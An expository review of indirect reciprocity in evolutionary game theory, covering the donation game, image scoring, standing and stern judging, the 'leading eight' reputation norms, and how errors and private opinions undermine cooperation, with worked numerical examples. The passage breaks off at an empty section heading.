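# Indirect reciprocity, reputation and signals of intent

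## The helping game, reputation and kinds of signal

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation in which people help those who have helped others. The helper expects nothing back from the person she helps, and any return comes from a third party who saw the good deed or heard about it. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes a pattern in which A sees B help C and then helps B.

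Biologists study indirect reciprocity because humans, unlike ants or bees, cooperate a great deal with non-relatives. Economists have a more practical interest in it. Nowak and Sigmund (2007) point out in *How Populations Cohere* that one-off dealings between strangers increasingly replace long associations between neighbours, and that online auctions depend heavily on buyers trusting people they will never meet.

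For this to work, A must know something about B that helps her predict how B will act. Such information is usually called reputation, meaning what others believe or have on record about someone and use to decide how to treat him. Researchers disagree about which facts people should use for this.

### The donation game

Most of the theory starts from a very small model, the donation game. A donor chooses whether to pay a cost c so that a recipient gains a larger benefit b. To pay is to cooperate, and to withhold help is to defect. An illustration in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* has two men, John and Bill, each of whom produces a blood factor that the other lacks. Giving blood costs the giver something and does the receiver more good than that. Let c = 1 and b = 3, and let each man decide whether to give to the other. John's payoffs are then:

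| | Bill gives | Bill refuses |
|---|---|---|
| John gives | 2 | −1 |
| John refuses | 3 | 0 |

If Bill gives, John gets 3 by refusing and 2 by giving. If Bill refuses, John gets 0 by refusing and −1 by giving. John does better by 1 if he refuses either way, and Bill can reason the same way about John. So both refuse and get 0, though each would have got 2 if both had given.

Cooperation also fails in a larger population. Evolutionary game theorists treat a behavior's payoff as the rate at which it spreads, through offspring or imitation. In a large population where a fraction x cooperate and people meet at random, a cooperator averages 3x − 1 and a defector 3x. The gap is wider in small groups because a cooperator cannot receive her own help. Under the formulas in Nowak's *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), five cooperators in a group of ten average 0.33 each, while the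 five defectors average 1.67. Defectors therefore spread until no cooperators remain, and the average payoff falls from 2, when everyone helps, to 0.

Everyone in the helping game is able to help, so a player's reputation reflects only willingness. According to *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (Giardini, Balliet and colleagues, 2021), people outside the game judge one another on both ability and willingness, and on other qualities, such as dominance, that vary from one society to the next.

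### Direct and indirect reciprocity

One way out of the dilemma is for the same two people to meet again. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed this mechanism, direct reciprocity, in 1971. Suppose that after each round John and Bill play another with probability w. Each can make his help depend on how the other has treated him. The best-known such rule is tit-for-tat, in which a player helps in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

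Two tit-for-tat players help each other in every round. The average number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), so each player gains (b − c)/(1 − w) on average. A player who always defects gains b from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat therefore resists constant defection when (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, or w > c/b. With c = 1 and b = 3, the chance of another round must exceed one third. This calculation counts future benefits at full value; as Nowak and Sigmund note, discounting them makes cooperation harder.

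Direct reciprocity works only when two people meet again and each is able to help the other. Nowak points out that people also help strangers in need and give to charities, which do not donate to their donors. He likens direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to the invention of money, with reputation as the money. Someone who helps one person gains a reputation that can lead others to help her.

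### How much people must know

Nowak derives how good the information must be for this to work. He considers a large population in which partners meet at random and, as in the table, each decides whether to help the other. Each knows the other's reputation with probability q. Defectors never help. Cooperators help unless they know that the partner is a defector, so they also help partners whose reputation they don't know.

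In a population of cooperators everyone gives and everyone receives, for a payoff of b − c, or 2. A defector who turns up among them gives nothing, and receives b whenever his partner does not know about him. That happens with probability 1 − q, so he averages b(1 − q). The cooperators do better than he does when

b − c > b(1 − q), that is, when q > c/b.

With these numbers q must exceed one third, because a defector saves 1 for certain and loses 3 with probability q. He averages 2.4 when q = 0.2, which is more than the cooperators around him, and 1.5 when q = 0.5, which is less. The inequality has the same form as the one for direct reciprocity, with the chance that a partner knows your reputation in place of the chance of meeting again. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) had earlier derived the same threshold from a more elaborate model in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The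 Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*.

The condition determines when a population of cooperators can keep defectors out, but not how cooperators become established. A lone cooperator among defectors averages −(1 − q), while everyone around her gets 0, so universal defection is also stable for any q below 1. With the same payoffs, cooperators start to gain on defectors only once their share of the population reaches c(1 − q)/(q(b − c)), which is three quarters at q = 0.4, half at q = 0.5 and about 6% at q = 0.9. Nowak also has a stricter test for finite populations under weak selection, which requires that the descendants of a single cooperator take over more often than they would by chance. On the present numbers, that takes a q above 0.6.

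One third is therefore a minimum, and it is the minimum for a very tidy world.

That model has only two kinds of player, defectors and cooperators who discriminate. If a third kind helps everybody, its members do exactly as well as the discriminating cooperators while there are no defectors, so they can become common by chance. Defectors can then spread because many players will never refuse to help them. When Nowak and Sigmund ran simulations with occasional mutations, cooperation rose and collapsed in this way in endless cycles.

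The derivation also assumes that reputations are correct. In *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016) restate q as the ability to tell good from bad and set it equal to 1 − 2μ, where μ is the probability that someone assigns the wrong reputation. This is the chance of calling a good person good, 1 − μ, minus the chance of calling a bad person good, μ. If half of all labels are wrong, they are no more informative than coin tosses, and q is zero. For q to exceed one third, fewer than one in three labels can be wrong.

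The model also implicitly assumes that everyone can see a person's type directly. Cooperators refuse to help the defectors they recognise, yet other cooperators go on treating them as cooperators. Real observers see a refusal and have to guess at the reason. Roberts (2015) states in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* that when people keep a simple score of past behaviour, those who withhold help from someone with a low score harm their own reputation, but giving to defectors erodes cooperation.

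Observers may also disagree. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, warn that when information is unreliable or private, people who apply the same standards can still judge the same person differently, which can cause cooperation to break down. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, found that earlier models left out the possibility that the people who assign reputations lack information about those they judge. Observers may also apply different standards. Modellers usually give everyone the same social norm, the rule by which observers turn an act into a good or bad reputation, although *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* notes that experiments show individuals vary.

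Most of these complications probably raise the threshold above one third, but partner choice may lower it. The players in the derivation meet at random, whereas people can often choose their partners and so avoid defectors without having to refuse anyone directly. In Roberts's simulations, partner choice produced almost maximal cooperation where random pairing produced cycles. The inequality is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular community will cooperate. It does show that good behaviour towards strangers has to be visible enough, to enough people, for those who practise it to gain more than they give up.

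### Four kinds of evidence about a stranger

The parameter q measures how often people know something about each other, but it doesn't specify what they know. Suppose Ann has to decide whether to help Ben, whom she has never met. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* describes reputations as signals of past behaviour, but Ann needs to predict how Ben will act. A signal of intent is anything Ben says or does from which she infers what he will do, and it can take several forms.

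Ann may know about one of Ben's past acts. Last week Carl asked Ben for help, and Ben refused. One view is that only past acts should count. In its standard model, image scoring, helping always improves a reputation and refusing always worsens it, so Ann should mark Ben down.

Ann may also know the context of Ben's act. For example, Carl may have turned away everyone who came to him. To take that into account, Ann needs second-order information, which includes Carl's reputation as well as what Ben did. People who favor judging acts in context hold that refusing a recipient with a bad reputation can be justified defection, and that when it is, it should not harm the donor's reputation.

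Ben may simply tell her that he will help the next person who asks. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk because it takes no resources to send and binds nobody. Some of them argue that it can still be informative if speaker and listener want sufficiently similar things. Researchers on the origins of language have long worried about the reliability of words, which have no natural connection to what they stand for. *The Social Origin of the Concept of Truth* contrasts speech, which takes few resources, with the peacock's train, which is hard to fake because it takes many.

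Or Ben may put down a deposit that he loses if someone proves that he cheated. This is a costly signal. On the most sceptical view, Ann should believe only signals of this kind, whose cost makes them worth sending only for those who will cooperate.

The four kinds overlap. Ben would have had to give up 1 to help Carl, so an act of help is already a costly signal. The sacrifice alone does not prove much, since a defector will give up 1 if he expects to gain more than that from people's trust. Acts also overlap with statements, because Ann rarely sees an act herself. When she hears of it from Dora, her evidence is Dora's statement, which Dora gave up nothing to make.

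### Three questions about a signal

Arguments about this evidence tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

To test whether a signal correlates with later cooperation, one compares the later cooperation rates of people who sent it and people who did not. If promises, for example, correlate with cooperation among people who had nothing to gain by promising, Ann would be justified in giving some weight to what Ben tells her.

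Promises may not remain informative once people reward them. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* makes the general point that individuals have an incentive to invest in building a good reputation as soon as having one benefits them. For example, suppose that nine in ten cooperators and two in ten defectors display a free signal, and that cooperators help everyone who displays it and no one else. Each act of help gives the recipient 3 units and takes 1 from the helper. In a population of cooperators, each receives 2.7 per meeting on average and gives up 0.9, for a net gain of 1.8. A defector among them gets 0.6. If defectors learn that the signal brings help and eight in ten start to display it, a defector gets 2.4, which is more than a cooperator gets. The signal is still more common among cooperators, at 90% against 80%, but the difference is too small to protect them. In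 this example, defectors do better than cooperators once more than 60% of defectors display the signal.

Giardini and colleagues describe how people discount an act, or a report of one, when they suspect that the actor wants to manipulate their beliefs. This gives observers some defence against manipulation, but they can also wrongly suspect a sincere helper.

Even if a signal predicts conduct well and continues to do so when it is rewarded, Ann will usually learn of it through gossip, a rating or a register, which someone may have falsified. Giardini and colleagues observe that the standard models mostly ignore this problem by treating what people hear as equivalent to what they would have seen. Conversely, a register that nobody can alter may preserve a promise perfectly, but Ann may still be unable to tell from it whether Ben meant the promise.

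Falsification is also worse than ordinary error. In the model that Számadó and colleagues started from, people who made random mistakes about one another could repair the damage by comparing notes often enough. Liars keep introducing new errors, which honest people then pass on. When Számadó and colleagues allowed dishonest ways of reporting to spread in that model, cooperation disappeared in almost every run. They attribute the collapse to the lack of selection for honesty, since players gained nothing by reporting truthfully.

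## The view that past acts alone should count

Ann's simplest option is to count how often Ben has helped and how often he has refused. Her record then holds only first-order information, meaning Ben's own acts and nothing about the people he dealt with.

The best argument for such a record is that people can keep it. To judge Ben's refusal in context, they must also know Carl's reputation, which depends on whom Carl had refused and therefore on those people's reputations. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, point out that this chain has no end. A group probably lacks all this information unless it keeps a central register or physically marks its offenders. People often manage without it. Someone considering a new business partner asks that person's former partners how he behaved, but usually not how they behaved themselves. Users of eBay and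 Airbnb see ratings that depend only on the past conduct of the person they are about to deal with.

With a first-order record, Ann also doesn't have to guess whether Ben refused Carl on principle or out of meanness, so two people who saw the same refusal have less to disagree about. Ben can't improve his score by talking, either. He has to help somebody, giving up 1 so that they receive 3, and they benefit even if he helps only for the sake of his score.

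### The 1998 simulation

Nowak and Sigmund built their model of image scoring on this kind of record. In the basic version, 100 players start each generation with a score of 0. The computer repeatedly picks two of them at random, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor gains a point for helping or loses one for refusing, and the recipient's score stays the same.

Each player also has a fixed threshold, k, and helps only recipients whose score is at least k. Scores run from −5 to 5 and thresholds from −5 to 6, so a player with k = −5 helps everyone and a player with k = 6 helps no one. A player with k = 0 helps newcomers and anyone else who has helped at least as often as they have refused.

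Help gives the recipient ten times the payoff that the donor gives up. There are 125 pairings in a generation, or 2.5 per player on average, so the same two players hardly ever meet twice and direct reciprocity cannot sustain helping. At the end of the generation, players leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. The offspring inherit their parent's threshold but not its score.

Nowak and Sigmund started with a random mixture of thresholds. After 20 generations, players with thresholds of −4, −1 and 0 dominated the population. By generation 150 almost everyone had a threshold of 0, and by generation 166 everyone did. Defectors died out because a single refusal to help took their scores below zero, after which the more demanding players refused to help them. The final spread of 0 over −1 and −4 was due to chance, because once the last defector has gone, nobody's score ever falls and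 all three thresholds produce the same behavior.

Very little punishment was enough for cooperation to prevail. In some runs it prevailed with only about two interactions per lifetime, even though a defector can be punished only if he acts first as a donor and later as a recipient, which then has a one-in-four chance of happening.

For a simplified version, in which a score reflects only the last act, Nowak and Sigmund worked out how long the game must go on. They assumed that every player is either a defector or a discriminator, who refuses people with a bad score and gives strangers the benefit of the doubt. Besides the familiar condition q > c/b, the average number of rounds in a lifetime must exceed

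(bq + c)/(bq − c).

With c = 1 and b = 3, that is 2 rounds if everyone knows all the scores and 5 if everyone knows half of them. The number grows without limit as q falls towards one third.

Group size matters for the same reason. In another set of simulations, only the recipient and about ten random onlookers saw each act, and players treated a recipient they knew nothing about as having a score of 0. As the onlookers' share of the group fell from about half to a tenth, the average share of cooperative strategies in the population fell from 90% in groups of 20 to 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

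These results support first-order records, but they cannot show that past conduct is informative about future conduct. Nowak and Sigmund assumed this by fixing each player's threshold for life. They tested whether players who act on the information do well.

### Tests on people

The biologist Manfred Milinski told MaxPlanckResearch (2008) that people behave altruistically because others are watching and they can profit from the better image. Wedekind and Milinski (2000) tested this idea in the laboratory in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*. Consistent with it, players who had been generous to others were more likely to receive help themselves.

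Players who help the generous and turn away the stingy could be using either image scoring or standing. The two rules differ only in how people treat a donor who has refused someone with a bad reputation. Under standing, that refusal does not harm the donor's reputation.

Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, planted in each group a player whom they had secretly instructed to refuse to help others. The other players eventually had to decide whether to help this person. Refusing lowered a player's reputation under image scoring but not under standing, so the researchers could infer which rule the group was following from how much help refusers later received.

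Tanabe, Suzuki and Masuda (2018), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Trinary Reputations*, count both experiments as evidence that people judge one another by image scoring. Xia, Gracia-Lázaro and Moreno (2020), in *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation*, are more cautious, saying that standing did no better than scoring in practice because the players had imperfect information or relied on gossip. This explanation would help the case for first-order records, since real communities have the same limitations.

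The experiments do leave a puzzle, though. People seem to use a rule that, according to most theorists, they would do better to abandon.

### Why punishing a defector does not pay

Suppose Ben has a good score and meets a known defector. If he refuses to help, he saves 1 but loses his good score, a drawback that Nowak and Sigmund conceded in 1998. If that score would have brought him help worth 3 with probability 0.8, he gives up 2.4 on average, so he would be 1.4 better off helping the defector.

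Making Ben's score less valuable would not solve the problem, because under image scoring he loses the same amount whomever he refuses. If his score brought him help with probability 0.2, he would give up 0.6 to save 1 by refusing a defector, but the same would be true of refusing a generous recipient. He does best to help everyone when the probability is above one third and no one when it is below. At exactly one third, he is willing to help some and refuse others, but only because helping and refusing leave him equally well off.

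Clark and colleagues explain this in terms of equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing his behavior. Image scoring gives at best a weak equilibrium, in which players also lose nothing by changing, so a slight change in payoffs is enough to break it.

Leimar and Hammerstein (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, showed analytically that the winning strategies in the early simulations are not in an individual's interest. The simulations had followed evolution within one small, isolated group, where chance can spread a strategy widely even if it doesn't benefit the individuals who use it.

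A selfish player does better to watch his own score. Tanabe and colleagues call this strategy Self and credit Leimar and Hammerstein with identifying it as a strong competitor. A Self player helps when he needs a better reputation and refuses when his reputation is good enough to withstand it, regardless of who is asking.

Nowak and Sigmund had come close to this in 1998, when they let donors consider their own scores as well as the recipients'. In one version, donors helped only if the recipient's score was high enough and their own was still below some target. When everyone could see all the scores, the most common strategy was to stop helping as soon as one's own score reached 1. Since these players still refused to help low scorers, 55% of interactions were cooperative. When donors looked only at their own scores, cooperation fell below 0.1%.

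Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) showed in *A tale of two defectors* that indirect reciprocity cannot rest on image scoring once players make errors. To see why, suppose that everyone is a discriminator, a score reflects only the last act, each player donates once and receives once per round, and 2% of attempts to help fail by accident.

In the first round, 2% of players get a bad score by mistake. In the second round, discriminators who meet one of these players correctly refuse to help and get bad scores themselves. Other discriminators then refuse to help them. The share of players with good scores shrinks by 2% each round and never recovers, because a player keeps a good score only if he meets someone who has one. After 35 rounds, about half of players have good scores.

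If one player who helps everybody joins this population, he has a good score 98% of the time, whereas the discriminators around him have one only half of the time. He averages about 1.9 per round and they average about 1. Players like him will therefore spread, which again lets defectors in.

### Scores that allow for a refusal

In the calculation above, one refusal takes a player from the best reputation to the worst. Tanabe and colleagues asked what happens when players can be good, neutral or bad. Helping moves a player up one step and refusing moves him down one, whoever the recipient is, so this is still image scoring.

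The most important strategy in their model is the lenient one of helping good and neutral recipients and refusing bad ones. A lenient player who refuses a defector drops from good to neutral. Most people he meets are good, so he soon helps one and becomes good again. A player who always defects drops to neutral and then to bad, and lenient players then stop helping him.

With an error rate of 2% in both acting and judging, Tanabe and colleagues found that image scoring supports stable cooperation whenever b/c is above 1.94, and that more than 94% of interactions are then cooperative. When b/c is above 12.5, lenient players coexist with some players who help everybody. Between 8.2 and 12.5, everyone is lenient. At the ratio of 3 used here, lenient players coexist with stricter players who refuse to help neutral recipients. These stricter players also help bad recipients, which looks odd but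 hardly matters because bad recipients are so rare.

The mixture answers the objection about Ben. As errors become very rare, the lenient share approaches 1 − c/b, or two thirds, and the other third refuse neutral players. If Ben refuses a defector and becomes neutral, he will need help about once before he can recover, with a one-in-three chance of missing a benefit of 3. His expected loss of 1 equals the 1 he saves by refusing, so punishing no longer leaves him worse off, though he still gains nothing by it.

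Self players can exploit this leniency. Among lenient players, a Self player can refuse when he is good and help when he is neutral, so he receives help every time and gives it only half the time. With c = 1 and b = 3, he averages 2.5 and the others average 2.

Tanabe and colleagues found that letting a refusal sometimes take a player from good to bad in one step was a remedy. When that happened half of the time, Self players could no longer invade, because they refuse every time they are good and so are repeatedly rated bad. Lenient players can also lose their good rating this way, but they seldom have to refuse anyone. Cooperation stayed at about 93%.

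These results hold only if everyone sees the same public reputation and judges by the same norm, errors are uncommon, and the game lasts many rounds. Tanabe and colleagues also tested only whether a cooperative population can resist small numbers of newcomers. If bad reputations were common at the start, a player who punished would have to refuse people often and would not regain a good reputation so easily.

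A longer memory can have much the same effect as a third category. In the model of Xia and colleagues, discriminators average a recipient's last few acts, giving extra weight to the latest one, and help if the average is above a threshold. A single justified refusal then does little damage. In their simplified calculation, players who always help, players who never help and discriminators each start as a third of the population. With c = 1 and b = 3, the average payoff is 1 for each of the first two kinds and 1.33 for discriminators. This result holds only if the threshold is below about one half, since otherwise discriminators stop helping one another.

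Too much tolerance removes the reason to help. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (Lee, Murase and Baek, 2021) replaces good and bad reputations with a continuous scale and lets players help a little more or a little less. If a player gives 10% less, his reputation might fall by 6%, and others might respond by giving him 3% less. With b = 3 and c = 1, he saves 0.10 and loses 0.09, so he gains by cutting back. In this model, cooperation is stable only if b/c is large enough to make up for the weaker response. When b/c is 3, others must respond to a small cut in help with a cut at least a third as large.

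### Sorting people by score

All these players punish by refusing to help, which lowers their own scores. *Stability of cooperation under image scoring in group interactions* (Nax, Perc and colleagues, 2015) avoids this problem by using scores to decide who plays with whom. Players in groups of five each have one unit, which they can keep or contribute. Contributions are multiplied by four and shared equally among all five members. A contributor gets back only 0.8 of her own unit, so within any group a player earns more by keeping it.

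Players who contribute more than the average get a high score, and the next groups form by rank, so nobody has to turn anyone away. Contributors end up together and earn 4 each, while groups of players who keep their unit earn 1 each. In simulations with 1,500 players, contributors took over completely.

The scores must contain some information about individuals. When Nax and colleagues scored players only by their group's total contribution, defectors received the same score as generous members of their group, and cooperation died out. In a large population, however, it was enough to sustain cooperation if a small fraction of scores reflected what the individual had done. The sorting is the model's weak point, because Nax and colleagues assume that something arranges people by score but do not say what. Even with sorting, a population in which everyone defects stays that way.

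### Simple records

Clark and colleagues kept the strict first-order record but changed the game so that two players meet and act at the same time, as John and Bill did. Each player's record counts the times he has defected, plus a few times he cooperated but was wrongly recorded as defecting. Two players cooperate if both their records are below a limit, K, and otherwise both defect. A player whose record reaches K can never get back below it.

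If K is too low, errors and justified refusals soon use up everybody's allowance of defections. Clark and colleagues give an example in which players live for five rounds on average and 2% of cooperative acts are recorded as defections. With a limit of one defection, only about 25% of players have good records at any time. With a limit of two, the share settles at about 99% if everyone starts with a clean record, and at 65% if everyone starts with a bad one. If K is too high, young players can cheat several times without consequences.

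When only past acts count, defecting against a defector hurts a player's record as much as defecting against a cooperator, so he needs another reason to treat the two differently. Clark and colleagues find one in the payoffs of the meeting itself. Let mutual cooperation be worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Call g the extra amount a player gets by defecting against someone who cooperates, and l the amount he loses by cooperating with someone who defects. If he is to cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones, he must give up less by cooperating with the good ones, so g must be smaller than l.

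In the donation game, g and l are equal. John loses 1 by giving, whether or not Bill gives, and mutual cooperation is worth 2, so g and l are both 0.5. This is the same indifference as Ben's, and it follows directly from the game that most of the theory uses.

The full condition is stricter and requires g to be less than l/(1 + l). It comes from two limits on the share of players who have good records. The share has to be greater than g, or a good record would be worth too little to stop a newcomer from cheating a cooperative partner. When lives are long and errors rare, the share also cannot exceed l/(1 + l), or a player with one defection left would cooperate with a defector to protect his record. If g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, the share can be between 50% and 71%. At the upper end, about half of all meetings are between two players with good records. In the donation game, the share would have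 to be above 50% and no more than 33%, which is impossible.

Simple records could work for John and Bill if a lone giver lost more. If defecting against a giver still earned 3 and mutual giving 2, a lone giver would have to lose more than 2, instead of the 1 he loses in the original game. Clark and colleagues give the example of animals that gang up on a predator, which is risky for each of them but much riskier for one that attacks alone. Giving blood or money to a stranger is different, because the donor gives up the same amount whatever the recipient is like. These first-order records therefore seem better suited to joint undertakings than to the one-sided help that the theory of indirect reciprocity began with.

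Even in a suitable game, players need long lives and fairly accurate records, and before acting, each must know how the other reads his record. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, and Clark and colleagues do not model how a group would get out of it.

In a companion paper, *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) compared records of only a player's own acts with records of what both players did in a meeting. Records of both players' acts can sustain any behavior that leaves players better off than the minimum they could secure for themselves, which is more than records of one player's acts can sustain. With the fuller record, an observer could at least see that Ben had refused someone who was refusing him.

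## The view that acts should be judged in context

Ann learns much less from Ben's refusal to help Carl if she also knows that Carl has a bad reputation. Suppose she thinks Ben is equally likely to be a defector, who never helps, or a discriminator, who tries to help only people with good reputations but fails by accident 5% of the time. If Ben had refused someone with a good reputation, she should think it 95% likely that he is a defector. But both types would refuse Carl, so she should still think it 50% likely.

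The view that acts should be judged in context underlies standing, which the economist Robert Sugden described in 1986. Observers treat refusing to help a good recipient as free-riding and refusing to help a bad one as justified defection.

### Four norms compared

Xia and colleagues set image scoring beside three norms that take account of the recipient. Under all four, a donor becomes good by helping a good recipient and bad by refusing one. The norms differ only over bad recipients:

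| Norm | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | good |
| Stern judging | bad | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad |

Suppose that Ann, Ben, Carl, Dora and Evan all start with good reputations and see everything that happens. The next table gives the donor's reputation after each of six acts, in order:

| Act | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
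|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl refuses Ann | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Ben refuses Carl | bad | good | good | bad |
| Dora helps Carl | good | good | bad | bad |
| Ann helps Ben | good | good | good | bad |
| Evan refuses Dora | bad | bad | good | bad |
| Carl helps Ann | good | good | good | bad |

Ben and Evan end up with bad reputations under image scoring, only Evan does under simple standing, and only Dora does under stern judging. Whether Evan was selfish or principled depends on whether Dora did wrong by helping Carl. Under shunning, one unprovoked refusal leaves all five with bad reputations, and Carl cannot make amends because nobody with a good reputation is left for him to help.

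Shunning and image scoring differ only over people who help a bad recipient. The two norms therefore work the same way for people who help the good and refuse the bad, and an accidental refusal spreads in the same way under both.

This problem can be solved if people sometimes don't know each other's reputations. Nakamura and Masuda studied a population in which donor and observer both know the recipient's reputation with probability q, and otherwise neither does. They found that cooperation was stable under versions of standing, judging and shunning in which observers approve of helping a stranger whose reputation is unknown and disapprove of refusing to help one. The condition was again q > c/b. Under shunning, a person with a bad reputation can then regain a good one by helping a stranger. The result also weakens the objection that judging in context requires an endless chain of information,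 because with b = 3 and c = 1 people need to know the recipient's reputation only a little more than a third of the time.

### Why refusing a defector pays

Under image scoring, Ben did better to help a known defector, because refusing would have damaged his own score. Under simple standing or stern judging, he can refuse, save 1 and keep his good reputation.

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* derives the value of a good reputation. In each round a player is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient, and his reputation changes only when he is a donor. He is therefore a recipient once, on average, between turns as donor. Others help him then if he is good and refuse if he is bad, so a good reputation is worth exactly one benefit, b. A defector who refuses a good recipient saves 1 by not helping and loses a benefit of 3.

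A player who helps everybody also does worse than a discriminator, because accidents always leave a few people with bad reputations. If 2% of players are bad, under simple standing he gives away on average 0.02 more than a discriminator per turn as a donor. Under stern judging he also loses a reputation worth 3 whenever he helps a bad player, so his average loss rises to 0.08. Discriminators can therefore keep out both defectors and the unconditional helpers who would let defectors in.

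Mistakes weaken these incentives. Suppose that observers assign the wrong reputation with probability μ, donors who mean to help fail with probability e, and observers mistake a refusal for help with probability d. Both norms are then stable when

b/c > 1/((1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − d)).

If each kind of error happens 10% of the time, b/c must exceed 1.54. When b/c is 3, each can happen up to about 22% of the time.

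It is surprising that the two norms have the same condition, because stern judging did better in many simulations. *Exact conditions* suggests that people lose more when they deviate from stern judging than from the other norm, as the unconditional helper does in the example above.

### The leading eight

The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched more widely for norms that can sustain cooperation. They also let observers consider the donor's previous reputation, which is third-order information. An observer then has eight situations to judge, since the donor was good or bad, the recipient was good or bad, and the donor helped or refused. With two possible verdicts in each, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways of judging. Donors can consider their own reputation and the recipient's, which makes four situations and 2⁴ = 16 ways of acting. That gives 256 × 16 = 4,096 combinations.

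Ohtsuki and Iwasa looked for combinations that lead to almost full cooperation when everyone follows them and errors are rare, and that no rare alternative can invade. They found eight, which researchers call the leading eight. Under all of them, good donors help good recipients and stay good, while anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A bad donor can become good by helping a good recipient, and a good donor can refuse a bad recipient and stay good. Image scoring and shunning are not among the eight because they don't allow this justified defection.

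Observers may approve or disapprove in the three remaining cases, all involving a bad recipient: a good donor helps, a bad donor helps, or a bad donor refuses to help. Two choices in each case give the eight norms.

These principles resemble everyday morality, and *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* describes them as matching the moral consensus in human societies. But norms can be stable without resembling everyday morality. According to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, another sixteen norms become stable once b is more than twice c. Under those norms, a bad person recovers his reputation by refusing to help a good one, which few people would regard as making amends.

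Staying, one of the leading eight, comes closest to Ann's reasoning about Ben. Under staying, a donor who meets a bad recipient keeps whatever reputation he had. Under simple standing and stern judging, a bad donor becomes good by refusing a bad recipient, although a defector would also have refused. Staying is also stable over a wider range of errors than the other seven.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced evolution with reinforcement learning, in which agents adjust their behaviour to the payoffs they have received. When agents almost always knew one another's reputations, all eight norms could sustain cooperation if agents valued a payoff in the next round at more than c/b of the same payoff now. Agents that began by always defecting could learn to cooperate under each norm. This is encouraging because most of the models described so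 far do not explain how a group gets out of universal defection.

Other recent models add larger groups or competition between norms. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026), groups with different norms compete while their environment changes, and stern judging usually beats the three other norms. In *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game* (2025), people contribute to joint projects, and all eight norms sustain substantial cooperation if the standards for judging others are moderate.

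### When opinions differ

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone holds the same opinion of each person. The assumption hardly matters under image scoring, because two observers who see the same act reach the same verdict. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about the recipient reach opposite verdicts whatever the donor does. Suppose Ann thinks Carl is bad and Dora thinks he is good. If Ben helps Carl, Ann will disapprove of Ben and Dora will approve. If Ben refuses, Ann will approve and Dora will disapprove. Under simple standing, they would disagree only if he refused.

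A disagreement about Carl thus leads to one about Ben, and then to others about everyone who deals with Ben. Suppose that everybody acts once per round, and that two observers watch every act but each misreads 5% of them, so that they see 9.5% of acts differently. If they follow stern judging and begin by agreeing about everyone, they disagree about 9.5% of people after one round, 33% after five and 44% after ten. Eventually they agree only half of the time, as they would by chance.

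Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all eight norms under such conditions. Players observed each act with a probability of 90%, misread 5% of what they observed, and kept their opinions to themselves. In populations of 50, with b = 5 and c = 1, followers of one norm at a time competed with players who always helped and players who always defected. Players tended to imitate those with higher payoffs. The table gives the three open verdicts for each norm and how common its followers were in the long run:

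| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Followers' long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (standing) | good | good | bad | 30.0% |
| L2 (consistent standing) | bad | good | bad | 89.1% |
| L3 (simple standing) | good | good | good | 0.5% |
| L4 | good | bad | good | 0.1% |
| L5 | bad | good | good | 0.5% |
| L6 (stern judging) | bad | bad | good | 0.0% |
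| L7 (staying) | good | bad | bad | 24.4% |
| L8 (judging) | bad | bad | bad | 50.0% |

The norms that almost vanished, L3 to L6, are the ones under which a bad donor becomes good by refusing a bad recipient. Defectors can therefore regain a good reputation by refusing one another, and they get more chances to do so as they become more common. When Hilbe and colleagues mixed the three kinds of player in equal numbers, followers of these four norms judged 31% to 50% of the defectors to be good.

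The 50% for L8 is misleading, because its followers come to think badly of everyone and never help. Under L1 and L7, unconditional helpers repeatedly displaced each norm's followers, and defectors then displaced the helpers. Only followers of consistent standing competed successfully with the other two groups, and even then cooperation rarely exceeded 65%. Even when everyone followed consistent standing and saw every act, cooperation fell below 70% once they misread more than 5% of acts.

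Hilbe and colleagues also studied the effects of a single disagreement in a population that otherwise thinks well of everyone. Under some norms the population always recovers, but under others it can end with everyone thinking badly of everyone else. Recovery is least likely and slowest under the norms called "stern judging" and "judging". Lee and colleagues, using continuous reputations, found that the speed of recovery depends mainly on how observers judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient. This is plausibly because two observers who accept such help can disagree about the recipient and still agree about the donor.

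These findings are a serious problem for judging in context, because stern judging does very well when everyone agrees but worst of all when people rely on their own observations.

### Repairing disagreements

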